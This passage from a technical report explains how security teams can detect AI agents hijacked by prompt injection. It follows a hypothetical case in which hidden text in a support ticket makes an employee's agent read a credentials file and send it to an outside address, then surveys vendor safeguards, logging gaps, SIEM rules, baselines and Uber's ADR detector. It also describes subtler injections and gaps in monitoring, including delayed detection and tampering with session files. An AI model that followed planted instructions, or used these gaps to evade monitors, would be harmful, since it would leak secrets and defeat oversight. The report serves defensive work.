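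The telemetry that Google lists does not include commands sent through the page debugger, so it could show that Codex opened the file store but not what it clicked there. Google designed these records to expose malicious extensions, such as those that steal cookies or redirect searches, but an agent's extension may legitimately do some of the same things.

Chrome 148 was due to include an early preview of more detailed records of when an extension runs code in a page or reads data from it. Google planned to filter these records and send them to a company's SIEM. They could help show that an extension read the credentials, if the filter kept that event.

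Google's auto browse agent is part of Chrome, so extension telemetry would probably miss it. A company could therefore have better evidence about another vendor's extension than about auto browse.

It is not entirely clear where companies can send extension telemetry. *New ways to navigate the AI era* (Still and Berschadski, 2026) announced in April that the data would also flow into SIEMs other than Google's own, Google Security Operations. But Google's May documentation required a Google Security Operations licence to view it. A company that uses another SIEM should confirm that the events arrive before writing rules that depend on them.

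### Auto browse's safeguards and who sees them

Google opened auto browse to eligible Workspace customers in the United States in April 2026, and administrators can turn it on by policy. In May, Google's help page still described the feature as unavailable to managed users, so a company should check its managed browsers to see whether employees have it.

Berschadski's August account of auto browse describes several safeguards. Chrome limits the agent to sites relevant to its task. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the agent proposes and vetoes any that do not fit the user's goal. The agent also stops for approval before important steps, such as submitting a payment, finalising a contract or sending a mass email.

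The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action. This should make it harder to manipulate, because the ticket's hidden paragraph never reaches it, but it also has less information to work with. In Dana's case, the critic might well stop the agent, because moving from a ticket to a credentials file is suspicious even without the page's text. A subtler instruction would be harder to catch, such as one to include another customer's details in the reply to the ticket. The agent would stay on the ticket site and perform an action that looks relevant, and the attacker, as the customer who wrote the ticket, could read the reply.

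Berschadski does not say how many attacks the critic stops or how many legitimate actions it blocks. Google pays researchers up to $20,000 for verified breaches of the agent's security boundaries, so it evidently thinks some may be possible.

Employees can follow the agent through a work log in the browser tab, which records its reasoning as it works, and through Chrome History, which tags the background pages it visited. *Google is adding a dedicated Chrome history tab* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that Google was also testing a separate Gemini tab for actions such as file downloads and password fills.

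These records would help Dana answer an investigator's questions, but the investigator may not be able to search them from the SIEM:

| Record | Where it appears | Route to a SIEM that the vendor describes |
|---|---|---|
| Auto browse's work log | The employee's tab | None |
| Agent tags on background pages | Chrome History | None |
| Requests for approval | The employee's browser | None |
| Vetoes by the critic | Not specified | None |
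| Transfers that Chrome scans | Administrator's log | Yes |
| Extension telemetry | Google Security Operations | Yes |

The missing vetoes matter most because a veto may be the earliest sign that someone has planted instructions in a ticket. If the record of it stays in Dana's browser, the security team won't know to remove the ticket. The tags in Chrome History would also be valuable in the SIEM because they mark the agent's activity directly, so analysts wouldn't have to infer it from timing.

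Until those records are available centrally, a company can use access policies to narrow down who acted. Chrome's `GeminiActOnWebBlockedForURLs` policy lets administrators block auto browse on chosen sites. If the policy covered the file store when the credentials file was opened in Chrome, auto browse probably didn't open it, but Dana, another agent or a thief could have.

A separate Chrome profile with its own account would give clearer evidence, because the "Profile user" field would contain the agent's name instead of Dana's. As with a separate computer, this would be less convenient, because the agent could no longer use the pages Dana already has open.

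### Atlas and its replacements

OpenAI's Atlas browser had a more serious logging gap than Chrome. In July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* stated that Atlas sent no logs to the Compliance API and did not connect to SIEM or eDiscovery tools. It warned companies not to use Atlas with confidential or production data. Atlas was nevertheless on by default on the Business plan, though it was off by default on the Enterprise plan.

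OpenAI has since dropped Atlas and moved agent browsing to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026, about a month after the planned announcement.

The old gap still affects investigations of earlier incidents. Atlas history did not transfer automatically to another browser, and users could clear it. If a hijacked agent used Atlas in June, an investigator may depend on whatever remains on the employee's Mac and on the logs of the sites the agent visited.

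The replacements leave more evidence in one respect. According to OpenAI's June documentation for the Codex extension, OpenAI stores browser activity that becomes part of the Codex conversation, including page text that Codex reads, screenshots and tool calls, but keeps no separate, complete record of what the agent does in Chrome. In Dana's case, the stored conversation might therefore contain the hidden paragraph, which Chrome's log fields would not.

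These records may not all reach the security team's SIEM. OpenAI's Compliance Logs Platform exports Codex prompts, responses and tool calls, but OpenAI doesn't list browser activity as a separate category. A company should run a test task and check whether the page text and screenshots appear in the export.

The September entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* announced policies that give administrators more control over the agent's browser and computer use. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes how administrators can block every site not on an approved list, and separately restrict uploads, downloads and full access to the debugging protocol. An approved list would have stopped Dana's agent from opening the outside form.

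Without such a list, Dana's protection depends on the approval settings. By default, the Codex extension asks before it uses each new website. Dana may have told it months ago that it could always use the file store, but it should still ask about the outside site, which would be new. If she sees that request and wonders why a ticket summary needs another website, she could discover the hijack. She won't see it if she has turned on the setting that allows all browser content, and an automatic reviewer may decide some requests instead of her.

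OpenAI records changes to these policies in the workspace's audit logs, so an investigator can check whether someone removed a restriction before an incident. The record of policy changes does not show which pages the agent visited.

### Recognising an agent from its behaviour

When no product log is available, a site can look for differences between people and software in the way they use a page. Three kinds of evidence are common:

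- **Timing.** An agent may pause while its model decides what to do, then enter a whole paragraph at once. A person usually types it letter by letter.
- **Pointer movement.** An agent may move the pointer straight to the middle of a button, or click without moving it at all. People tend to curve, overshoot and correct.
- **Browser fingerprint.** A site can combine details such as the browser version, screen size, fonts and graphics hardware. An automated browser on a server may have an unusual combination.

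A fingerprint is most useful for detecting an agent in a remote browser, because an agent in Dana's own Chrome produces the same screen, font and graphics hardware details as she does. The agent's timing and pointer movements can still differ from hers, but its developer can add delays and curved paths to imitate a person.

Harmless tools can also look like agents. Password managers fill in fields at once, dictation software enters whole sentences, and some people use assistive technology instead of a mouse. A company that treats all such input as suspicious would flag some employees because of a disability.

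Even a detector with a low error rate can produce many false alarms, because people run most sessions. Suppose agents ran 200 of 10,000 browser sessions. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of human sessions would produce these results:

| | Agent sessions | Human sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 9,800 |
| Flagged | 180 | 196 |

Its precision would be 180/376, or about 48%, so more than half of the sessions it labelled as agents would belong to people. That might be good enough to choose sessions for further review, but it would be weak evidence against a particular employee.

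The figures also rest on the assumption that each session has only one operator. That assumption fails when Auto browse stops and asks Dana to finish a purchase or send an email herself. A detector that gives the whole session one label would attribute her click to the agent or the agent's work to her. Labeling each action separately would avoid this, but a single click provides much less evidence than a full session.

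### Signed requests from agents

A site would not have to guess if agents identified themselves. An agent can put its name in the user agent field, but any other program can copy that text. Web Bot Auth, a scheme that engineers have been developing through the IETF, uses digital signatures to make the identification harder to fake:

1. The company that operates the agent publishes a public key on its own website.
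2. The agent's software signs each web request with the matching private key.
3. The visited site fetches the public key, checks the signature and records which operator made the request.

A signed request includes header lines like these:

```
Signature-Agent: "https://agent-vendor.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796461200;expires=1796461260;
  keyid="key-7";tag="web-bot-auth"
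Signature: sig1=:...:
```

The `@authority` entry ties the signature to the site that receives the request, so that site can't reuse it to impersonate the agent elsewhere. The two times are 60 seconds apart, which limits how long anyone can reuse the request.

A valid signature identifies the agent's operator. It does not by itself identify Dana or her task, because one key, like one `client_id`, may cover everyone who uses the vendor's agent. The file store would have to combine the signature with Dana's login to record both the agent and Dana.

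Signatures suit remote browsers best because the vendor can keep the private key on its own servers. If the key were on Dana's laptop, malware there might steal it and use it to sign requests. An agent that moves her mouse in an ordinary browser doesn't sign its requests, so an unsigned request could come from either a person or an agent.

Chrome's Device Bound Session Credentials let a website tie a login to one computer, so a thief who copies Dana's cookies can't easily use them elsewhere. Google began rolling this out in Chrome 145 on Windows and Chrome 147 on macOS. The feature helps an investigator rule out a remote thief, but it can't distinguish Dana from an agent in her browser because both use the same computer.

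### Why a hijacked browser agent looks the same

Signatures and page tags, like a valid access token, can identify the agent but not whose instructions it was following. The signatures and tags would be the same if Dana herself had asked her agent to move the credentials to a new supplier's site.

Chrome records one clue to where a hijack began in its "Referral URLs" field, which lists the addresses that led to an event. If the agent reached the outside form by following a link in the ticket, the ticket's address may appear there, and an investigator would know which page to read. If the agent entered the form's address directly, the field might be empty. The record would look the same if Dana had asked the agent to follow the customer's link.

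The investigator still needs Dana's request and the text of the ticket, which OpenAI's stored conversations may contain. Auto browse's work log is a weaker substitute, because the agent writes it after reading the planted text and could describe the paste as a normal part of handling the ticket.

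## Writing SIEM rules and baselines for agent activity

Dana's hijack leaves one line in the file store's log, ten events in Cowork's telemetry and several more in EDR. Each system has its own names for the account, the action and the time. A detection rule may have to treat these records as one timeline. That requires common field names and a join key, a value that appears in two records and shows that they belong together.

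### Common field names

OpenTelemetry defines standard field names for generative AI, such as `gen_ai.tool.name` for the name of a tool and `gen_ai.conversation.id` for the ID of a session. Products don't have to use these names, and Cowork's events use `tool_name` instead. Honeycomb, which sells software for analysing telemetry, notes that Claude Code sets several of the standard fields itself, but a company may have to rename fields from other products before it can search events from all of them together.

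The field names in OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. The old official page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now only links to the new location. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says existing software should keep its old format by default. A company can therefore receive both names at once, and a rule that searches only for the new one will silently miss events from older software.

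The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) covers security logs in general, including logins, file changes and database queries. Version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added an optional group of AI fields called the `ai_operation` profile, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. Documentation from Tenzir, which makes software for processing security data, shows that these fields include a session identifier and a role code, which is 1 for a human user, 3 for a tool and 4 for an agent. The role code could mark Dana's request as coming from a person and the ticket's text as coming from a tool. OCSF recommends both fields but doesn't require them.

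The AI fields also don't apply to every event. lmodel's *Class*, a machine-readable rendering of a development version of OCSF, attaches them to API calls, database activity and process activity. OCSF has separate event classes for file activity, email and logins, so a system that logs Dana's file read as file activity has no standard place to record the agent's session.

Microsoft has a third set of names for its SIEM, Sentinel. Version 0.1.0 of its agent schema has optional fields for the agent, the employee, the session and the tool. Each product can name its own actions, because agents can do so many things. Sending a message might be `sendMail` in one product and `message.create` in another.

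| To find | OpenTelemetry | OCSF | Microsoft Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `message_context.uid` | `EventSessionId` |
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.id` | `message_context.service`, which can also hold a model or an API | `SrcAgentId` |
| Tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` | `api.operation`, in API events | `ToolName` |
| Employee | None among the required or recommended fields for an agent call | `actor.user` | `ActorUsername` |

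Even fields with the same name can hold different things. Sample OCSF events from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, put the agent in `actor.user`, with the type "AI Agent". A rule that expects an employee in that field would count the agent as a person, much as it would with a token that puts the agent in `sub`.

Some applications name both the agent and a person in one record. Google's *AgentAttributionInfo* describes a part of Google Workspace's activity records that holds the agent's type, identifier, name and owner's email address. The owner may not be the person who made the request, because colleagues can share an agent.

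The maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have begun working to bring the two together. For now, detection engineers have to write and maintain the mappings themselves.

### Joining four records

Suppose the SIEM now stores every record under common names. An analyst starts from the moment Cowork read the file and looks for matching records elsewhere:

| Record | Logged time | Identifiers | Basis for the join | Exact or guess |
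|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork: `Read` succeeded | 09:14:07 | `prompt.id=p-71`, Dana's account | Same `prompt.id` as Cowork's nine other events | Exact |
| EDR: `claude.exe` read `credentials.txt` | 09:14:07 | Computer, process, `account=dana` | Same account and second as Cowork's event | Guess |
| File store: `credentials.txt` read | 09:14:07 | File, `account=dana` | Same file, account and second as the EDR event | Guess |
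| Messaging service: message to an outside address | 09:13:58 | Recipient, `account=dana` | Same account as Cowork's tool call at 09:14:10, after a clock correction | Guess |

Only Cowork's own events share an identifier. The two guesses about the file are well supported, because three systems recorded a read under Dana's account in the same second. The message is harder to place because its service's clock runs twelve seconds slow in this example, so the message appears to have been sent before the agent opened the ticket. A rule that requires the ticket to come first would miss the theft.

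Synchronising clocks fixes that problem, but records can also arrive late. If a rule runs every five minutes and searches only for events from the previous five, it will miss a Microsoft 365 Copilot record that arrives an hour after the event. The rule has to search further back and ignore events it has already reported.

A guess is less reliable when the account is busier. Suppose programs using Dana's account read 600 files from the file store in an eight-hour day, or one every 48 seconds on average. If the analyst accepts any read within five seconds before or after Cowork's event, there is about a 19% chance that an unrelated read falls in that window. If ten equally busy employees share a service account, the chance is about 88%. Real activity comes in bursts, so the risk is higher at busy times. Also matching the file name would reduce this risk, but Cowork exports file paths only if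 the company has turned on `toolDetails`.

A shared trace identifier avoids the guesswork. According to Greptime, an agent and an MCP server normally record two unconnected traces. If both support W3C Trace Context, a standard for passing an identifier along with each request, the server's record appears under the agent's. OpenTelemetry's MCP fields also include a session identifier and a request number, which together can identify a single call. The file store's records can be linked to the same trace only if the MCP server passes the trace identifier on and the file store logs it.

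Until then, the SIEM should store how it matched the records in each join. A company might let a rule block an agent automatically when the records share an identifier, but send an analyst the cases where the SIEM matched them by timing.

### A forbidden action

The simplest kind of rule lists things that agents should not do:

```
FROM file_reads
WHERE program = "claude.exe"
  AND file IN secret_files
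ALERT
```

If `credentials.txt` is on the list, this rule catches Dana's hijack. It also catches overreach. It needs only the EDR record, so a bad join can't break it.

The same rule fires when Dana asks her agent to update a program's settings and the task requires a password from the file. Such alerts could be common among developers, since credential access made up more than half of the blocked actions in Sophos's data on coding agents.

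The rule misses passwords stored anywhere else, and a company can't list every email or chat message that contains one. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public, still-updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that an agent's tools may reach credentials in document stores, code repositories, email, chat and note-taking applications.

A decoy is more precise. The security team creates a file of fake credentials that no task needs and alerts on any read of it. Some harmless agents will still trigger the alert, such as one that summarises everything in a folder, and an attacker who names the real file won't trigger it.

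### A suspicious sequence

A sequence rule looks for steps that are more suspicious together than separately:

```
IN ONE session, WITHIN 30 minutes:
  content_read  WHERE author IS external
  THEN file_read  WHERE file IN secret_files
  THEN data_sent  WHERE recipient IS external
ALERT
```

This rule matches Dana's session but would not match the settings update, because no text from an external author came before it. The schema fields above don't record whether an author is external, so the company has to work that out itself, perhaps from the ticket system's customer list. The rule also cannot show that the password was in the message, because it checks only the order of events.

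How many false positives the rule raises depends on which data the company lists as secret. If the list includes customer records, the rule will match ordinary support work, in which an agent reads a customer's ticket, looks up their account and sends a reply. If 3,000 sessions a day do this, the rule will raise 3,000 alerts a day.

The team could alert only when the recipient isn't the ticket's author. That would remove most of those alerts and still catch Dana's hijack, where the message went to a new address. It would miss a customer who plants an instruction to include another customer's details in the reply.

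Attackers can also spread the steps over time. MITRE describes instructions that take effect only after a later event, such as the user's next request. If Dana's agent stores the text in memory and acts on it the next day, the steps have different session identifiers. A rule that covered all activity under her account for a week could still connect them, but it would also connect a lot of unrelated work.

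### A mismatch between sources

Agent products and computers should record some of the same actions. A third kind of rule alerts when one of the two records is missing:

```
FROM edr_file_reads AS e
WHERE e.program = "claude.exe"
  AND NO cowork_tool_result
      WITH same account, WITHIN 10 seconds
ALERT
```

A SIEM rule can flag file reads by an agent's process that have no matching tool call in the agent's telemetry. This can expose a malicious plugin that reads files without a tool call, or malware that has taken over the agent's process. It can also show that someone has switched off the agent's telemetry. A similar rule could look for stolen credentials by flagging file store reads under an agent's name that match no activity on any company computer.

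Dana's hijack would not trigger it. Cowork, EDR and the file store all record the read, and their records agree.

Harmless mismatches are common. The program reads its own settings files at startup without making a tool call, and a collector may fail for an hour. To reduce these alerts, the team can exclude the program's own folders, wait for late records, and require that other Cowork events arrived from the same computer during that hour, which shows that the export was working.

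### Mapping the rules to MITRE ATLAS

Security teams often label their rules with MITRE's technique numbers so that they can compare products and find gaps. The July 2026 version of MITRE's catalogue has entries for each stage of Dana's case and for the use of a stolen token:

| Event | ATLAS technique | Rule that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger puts instructions in a ticket | AML.T0093, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Sequence (the ticket read) |
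| The agent follows the instructions | AML.T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | None |
| The agent makes tool calls for the attacker | AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation | Sequence (the calls, not who wanted them) |
| The agent reads the credentials | AML.T0098, AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Forbidden action; sequence |
| The agent sends them out | AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Sequence |
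| A thief uses a stolen token | AML.T0091.000, Application Access Token | Mismatch |

The rules cannot detect a prompt injection directly, because it happens inside the model. They can match what the agent read beforehand and what it did afterwards, but neither event proves that the text caused the action.

A mapping also doesn't measure how well a rule works. *What's New in New-Scale July 2026* (Chelmo, 2026) announces that the SIEM maker Exabeam now has 90 detections for agent behaviour and scores its customers' coverage against an OWASP list of agent risks. A rule that matches all support work would count towards coverage as much as one that fires only on thefts.

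### How a baseline scores an agent

A baseline can flag attacks that no rule describes. It might record which tools and files each session used, how much data it sent, which outside addresses it contacted and when it ran. Exact sequences of actions are less useful, because they vary between runs of the same request.

A simple rarity score shows how this works. Suppose *N* earlier sessions are on record and *n* of them included a certain action. The score for that action is:

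score = log₁₀((N + 1) / (n + 1))

Each extra point means the action is about ten times rarer. Adding one to both counts keeps the score finite when nobody has seen the action before.

Dana's company has 200 support workers, whose agents ran 20,000 sessions in the past month. The actions in her hijacked session would score as follows:

| Action | Earlier sessions that included it | Score |
|---|---|---|
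| Open a ticket | 19,800 | 0.00 |
| Send a message to an outside address | 1,999 | 1.00 |
| Read from the file store | 399 | 1.70 |
| Read `credentials.txt` | 0 | 4.30 |

The team catches the hijack if it flags any session containing an action that scores at least 3. Adding the scores would be misleading, because reading `credentials.txt` is also a read from the file store and would count twice.

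The score depends on the comparison group. If the team compared Dana's agent only with its own 100 sessions that month, a new action could score at most log₁₀(101), or about 2, so nothing would reach the threshold. If the team added 80,000 sessions from developers' agents to the support agents' sessions, and 8,000 of those added sessions read a credentials file of the same name, the score for the hijack of Dana's agent would fall to 1.10. The 200 support agents alone are a better group because they do similar work and have enough history.

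When a company records an agent's actions under an employee's name, those actions become part of the employee's baseline. It would be very unusual for an employee to read 300 files in a minute, but her agent may do it routinely. Once her account's history includes many of these bursts, a thief who uses her password to download 300 files no longer stands out.

### Why an agent's normal behaviour changes

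A person's job tends to change slowly, but a company can change the work of hundreds of agents overnight. Suppose it puts next year's price list in a new folder, and 150 support agents read it the next day. If the SIEM updates its counts each night, all 150 sessions, more than a fifth of the group's total for the day, score 4.30, the same as the theft. If the counts update after every session, the score falls below 3 after about 20 readings. But an attacker who hijacked 20 agents in the same way would also lower the score, making later thefts look normal.

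Changes to an agent's standing instructions have a similar effect. If an administrator adds "check the price list before replying", every support agent may start using the file store more often, even though employees' requests haven't changed.

Model updates are harder to notice, since a new model may choose different tools for the same request. Greptime notes that an application can request a model by a general name and receive an answer from a specific dated version. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the two names, `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model`. A team that stores only the requested name may not know why hundreds of agents have changed their behaviour.

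One remedy is to keep a separate baseline for each combination of model and agent version. OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.agent.version` field identifies the agent version, if the product supplies it. But every new baseline starts empty, and with a threshold of 3, a new action can't trigger an alert until the baseline has 999 sessions. The 200 support agents would reach that number in about a day and a half, but Dana's agent alone would take ten months, by which time the model would probably have changed again.

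### Microsoft's risk detections for agents

Microsoft offers a commercial version of this approach in Entra ID Protection, which learns the normal activity of agents registered in Entra Agent ID and flags departures from it. In its May 2026 documentation, Microsoft lists six agent detections. Two of these are an administrator's confirmation that an agent is compromised and a match with attack patterns known to Microsoft. The other four could in principle apply to Dana's hijack, if her company had registered the agent:

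| Detection | What triggers it | Would Dana's hijack trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets resources it doesn't usually access | Probably not, if it uses the file store regularly |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | Probably not, because it can use tokens it already has |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to reach something it isn't authorised to use | No, because it had permission for every call |
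| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in for an employee whose account is already flagged | Only if Dana's account was already flagged |

All six detections ran offline in May, meaning Microsoft calculated them after the sign-in. The hijack lasted about ten seconds, while Microsoft says offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for real-time ones.

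The detections only partly cover agents that use an employee's access. The risky-user detection explicitly covers delegated sign-ins, but it flags the agent because of a problem with the employee's account, not because of anything the agent did. Microsoft's overview describes the agent detections as for autonomous agents. Dana's agent resembles what Microsoft calls an assistive agent, which Red Canary's Graeber describes as working for a signed-in user with delegated permissions. The documentation doesn't establish whether the baseline detections work equally well for assistive agents. The system doesn't cover an agent that runs under Dana's own login without an entry in Agent ID.

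A risk flag also needs a policy that acts on it. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* describes a ready-made policy that blocks high-risk agent identities. Agents with their own user accounts need a second policy. The guide suggests these policies can stop an agent before it completes an attack, but when detection runs offline, they can do so only if the attack lasts longer than the detection delay. It also says legitimate agents are unaffected, which can't be guaranteed because a harmless new task can look unusual.

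Analysts can correct the system in two ways. They can choose "Confirm safe" to tell it to stop flagging similar activity, or "Dismiss risk" to close the case but keep the detection active. If an analyst mistakes a hijack for normal work, "Confirm safe" is the worse choice because it could also hide the next hijack.

Microsoft doesn't give the recall or false positive rate of these detections, and there appears to be no public measurement of either for behavioural baselines on companies' agents. The dispute over whether insider-threat methods work for agents is therefore unsettled. A company could roughly estimate its own recall by planting harmless test instructions in its tickets, but it would need many of them. If it caught 20 of 30 test hijacks, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 47% to 83%.

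### One hijack in 10,000 sessions

Hijacks are probably much rarer than agent sessions were in the browser example, so false alarms are a bigger problem here. Suppose a company's employees run 10,000 agent sessions a day and an outsider hijacks one of them. Suppose also that the company's detector has a recall of two-thirds and a false positive rate of 1%.

The team wants to know P(H | A), the probability that a session was hijacked (H) given that it raised an alert (A). Bayes' rule gives:

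P(H | A) = P(A | H) × P(H) / [P(A | H) × P(H) + P(A | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H | A) = (2/3 × 0.0001) / (2/3 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0066

Each day, the detector wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,999 harmless sessions and catches an average of 0.67 hijacks, so under 1% of its alerts are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, analysts spend about 17 hours a day on them.

Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. In the example, if the detector caught every hijack but kept its 1% false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real would rise only from 0.66% to 0.99%.

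For half the alerts to be real, false alarms must equal detections:

9,999 × false positive rate = 2/3

The required rate is about 0.0067%, or 1 in 15,000 harmless sessions. That is 150 times lower than the detector's rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.66% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 40% |
| 1 in 15,000 | 0.67 | 50% |
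| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 87% |

The hijack rate here is assumed, and the real rate could be much lower. If one session in 100,000 were hijacked, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 150,000.

A team can reduce false alarms by checking only the sessions that read content an outsider could have written, since an indirect prompt injection requires such content. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 sessions do, the detector would raise about 10 false alarms a day instead of 100, and 6% of its alerts would be real. This assumes that the 1% false-alarm rate also holds for those 1,000 sessions, which is optimistic if most of them are support work that resembles the attack.

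Requiring two detectors to agree could help more. If each has a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag one harmless session in 10,000. If each independently catches two-thirds of hijacks, both will catch 44% of them, and about 31% of the alerts will be real. In practice, the errors will often coincide. For example, when the company moves its shared passwords to a new folder, an agent that needs one may trigger both the rarity score and the sequence rule.

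False alarms also tend to share a source. If 60 of the 100 daily false alarms come from one team's nightly job, a single exception can remove them all, but it needs to be narrow enough that a hijacked agent can't use it to avoid detection. The remaining 40 would still outnumber the real alerts by 60 to 1.

Some rules may already reach 1 in 15,000. An alert on a well-placed decoy file could plausibly do so, because few tasks would open the file. A rarity score with a threshold of 3 is unlikely to, since one new folder can set off 150 alerts in a day. Rarity scores are more useful for deciding which alerts from other rules to examine first.

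To be 95% confident that a rule's false positive rate is below 1 in 15,000, a team would need to test the rule on about 45,000 harmless sessions without a single false alarm. The company runs that many sessions in less than a week, but at one hijack a day, the team would first have to find and exclude the four or five that were hijacked.

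## Detecting a hijack by comparing the request with the actions

A detector can also compare the agent's calls with Dana's typed request, which none of the rules or baselines described so far uses. Summarising a ticket doesn't require reading a credentials file or sending a message to an outside address, so the detector can flag the session even if nobody has listed `credentials.txt` as secret.

To tell a hijack from overreach, the detector also needs the ticket, whose hidden paragraph asks for those two extra steps:

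| Step | Does Dana's request call for it? | Does the ticket's text call for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the ticket | Yes | No |
| Read `credentials.txt` | No | Yes |
| Send the contents to an outside address | No | Yes |

If the agent had overreached, the last two rows would contain "No" twice. A detector therefore has to read the whole session, including the request, everything the agent read and every call it made. A SIEM query can't fill in this table, because no log field records what a summary requires. Recent systems use a language model to make that judgement.

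### How Uber's system works

*ADR*, a paper from Uber published in May 2026, describes one such system in detail. The system, called Agentic AI Detection and Response, had then been in daily use at the company for more than ten months. It covers over 7,200 computers and processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day.

A small program on each MacBook, the sensor, reads the session files that Cursor, Claude Code and another coding assistant, Cline, save on the computer. From these it rebuilds each session:

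- the employee's prompts
- the agent's reasoning between steps
- each MCP tool call, with its arguments and result
- the MCP servers and software packages available to the agent

The sensor runs once an hour and takes 0.182 seconds on average. Dana's hijack lasted about ten seconds, so Uber's analysts might learn of a similar one in time to change the passwords, but not to stop the theft. A hijacked agent could also tamper with its session file before the sensor's next run.

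A language model then screens every session for warning signs, such as phrases typical of planted instructions, requests that touch credentials, and risky combinations of ordinary steps. Its prompt tells it to escalate when in doubt. A second model investigates the sessions that remain and can consult three sources:

- the source code of an MCP tool, which may do something other than its description suggests
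- a library of known attacks, with guidance on recognising each one
- the company's security policies

Uber extends the library with an offline program that develops new attacks. One AI agent varies known attacks, another runs the variants in an isolated environment, and a third writes guidance on the successful ones. The program scores each variant as

F = ε × σ × τ^1.2

where ε measures how far the attack got, σ how harmless it looked and τ how much damage it could do. The exponent gives extra weight to damage. The highest-scoring variants become the starting point for the next round.

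### Results on 302 tasks

Uber's engineers tested the system on ADR-Bench, a benchmark of 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks. The tasks average 28.5 tool calls and use 133 MCP servers in total. The engineers adapted some tasks from other benchmarks, based others on published incidents and Uber's own experience, and had GPT-4 write more harmless ones. In some of the malicious tasks, an agent breaks company policy without an attacker being involved.

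The engineers also ran three existing detectors on the same tasks. ALRPHFS compares an agent's behaviour with 301 stored attack patterns and sends unclear cases to a language model. GuardAgent checks behaviour against 47 security policies, and Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a prompt classifier with fixed rules.

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 42) | False alarms (of 260) | Cost per task | Average delay |
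|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | $0.024 | 18.5 s |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | $0.001 | 9.2 s |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | $0.012 | 9.4 s |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | $0.459 | 93.8 s |

ADR's lead is large, though Uber designed both the system and the test. With only 42 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 50% to 80%. Its results also varied widely between groups of attacks:

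| Goal of the attack | Caught |
|---|---|
| Getting in and running malicious actions | 13 of 19 |
| Abusing permissions | 1 of 5 |
| Bypassing security controls | 5 of 5 |
| Corrupting data or the agent's reasoning | 5 of 9 |
| Disrupting operations | 4 of 4 |

Planted instructions like those in Dana's ticket belong to the group in which 13 of 19 attacks were detected, and *ADR* gives no separate figure for them. The worst result was for attacks that misuse access the agent already has or fake an agent's identity, where only 1 of 5 was detected. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the interval runs from under 1% to about 72%. The failure is still important despite the small sample, because hijacked delegated agents are hard to recognise when they misuse legitimate access.

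ADR did better on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in emails, web pages and other content that an agent reads:

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 38) | False alarms (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 37 | 21 |

Perfect recall on AgentDojo is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark's standard attacks are fixed texts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that such attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. The same system wrongly flagged 5.5% of harmless tasks on AgentDojo and none on ADR-Bench, so its false positive rate depends heavily on the work it monitors.

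Uber's engineers also measured what each part of the system contributes. The first model settled 40.7% of the tasks alone, in 2.3 seconds each, while tasks that reached the second model took 29.7 seconds. When they removed the first model and sent everything to the second, recall rose from 67% to 80% and two false alarms appeared. The average cost rose from $0.024 to $0.031 per task, and the delay rose to 28.1 seconds. The published recall for that run, 0.805, fits 33 of 41 attacks, so one of the 42 seems to be missing.

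If Uber's daily sessions resembled the benchmark, removing triage would add about $70 in model fees and about 77 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, those alarms would take analysts almost 13 hours. Saving analysts' time is therefore a better reason to keep triage than saving fees.

Removing the second model's access to source code hurt detection the most. Recall fell to 57%, and the published scores imply about five false alarms. Removing the policies made almost no difference. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) also supports checking source code. It compares each tool's description with a summary of what its code does, and detects tools with instructions hidden in their descriptions with 93.8% accuracy. Checking source code would not help much with Dana's ticket, because all the tools her agent used had accurate descriptions.

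The test used two models, GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025. Current models might catch more attacks, but they would also be monitoring newer agents for newer attacks.

### From the benchmark to daily use

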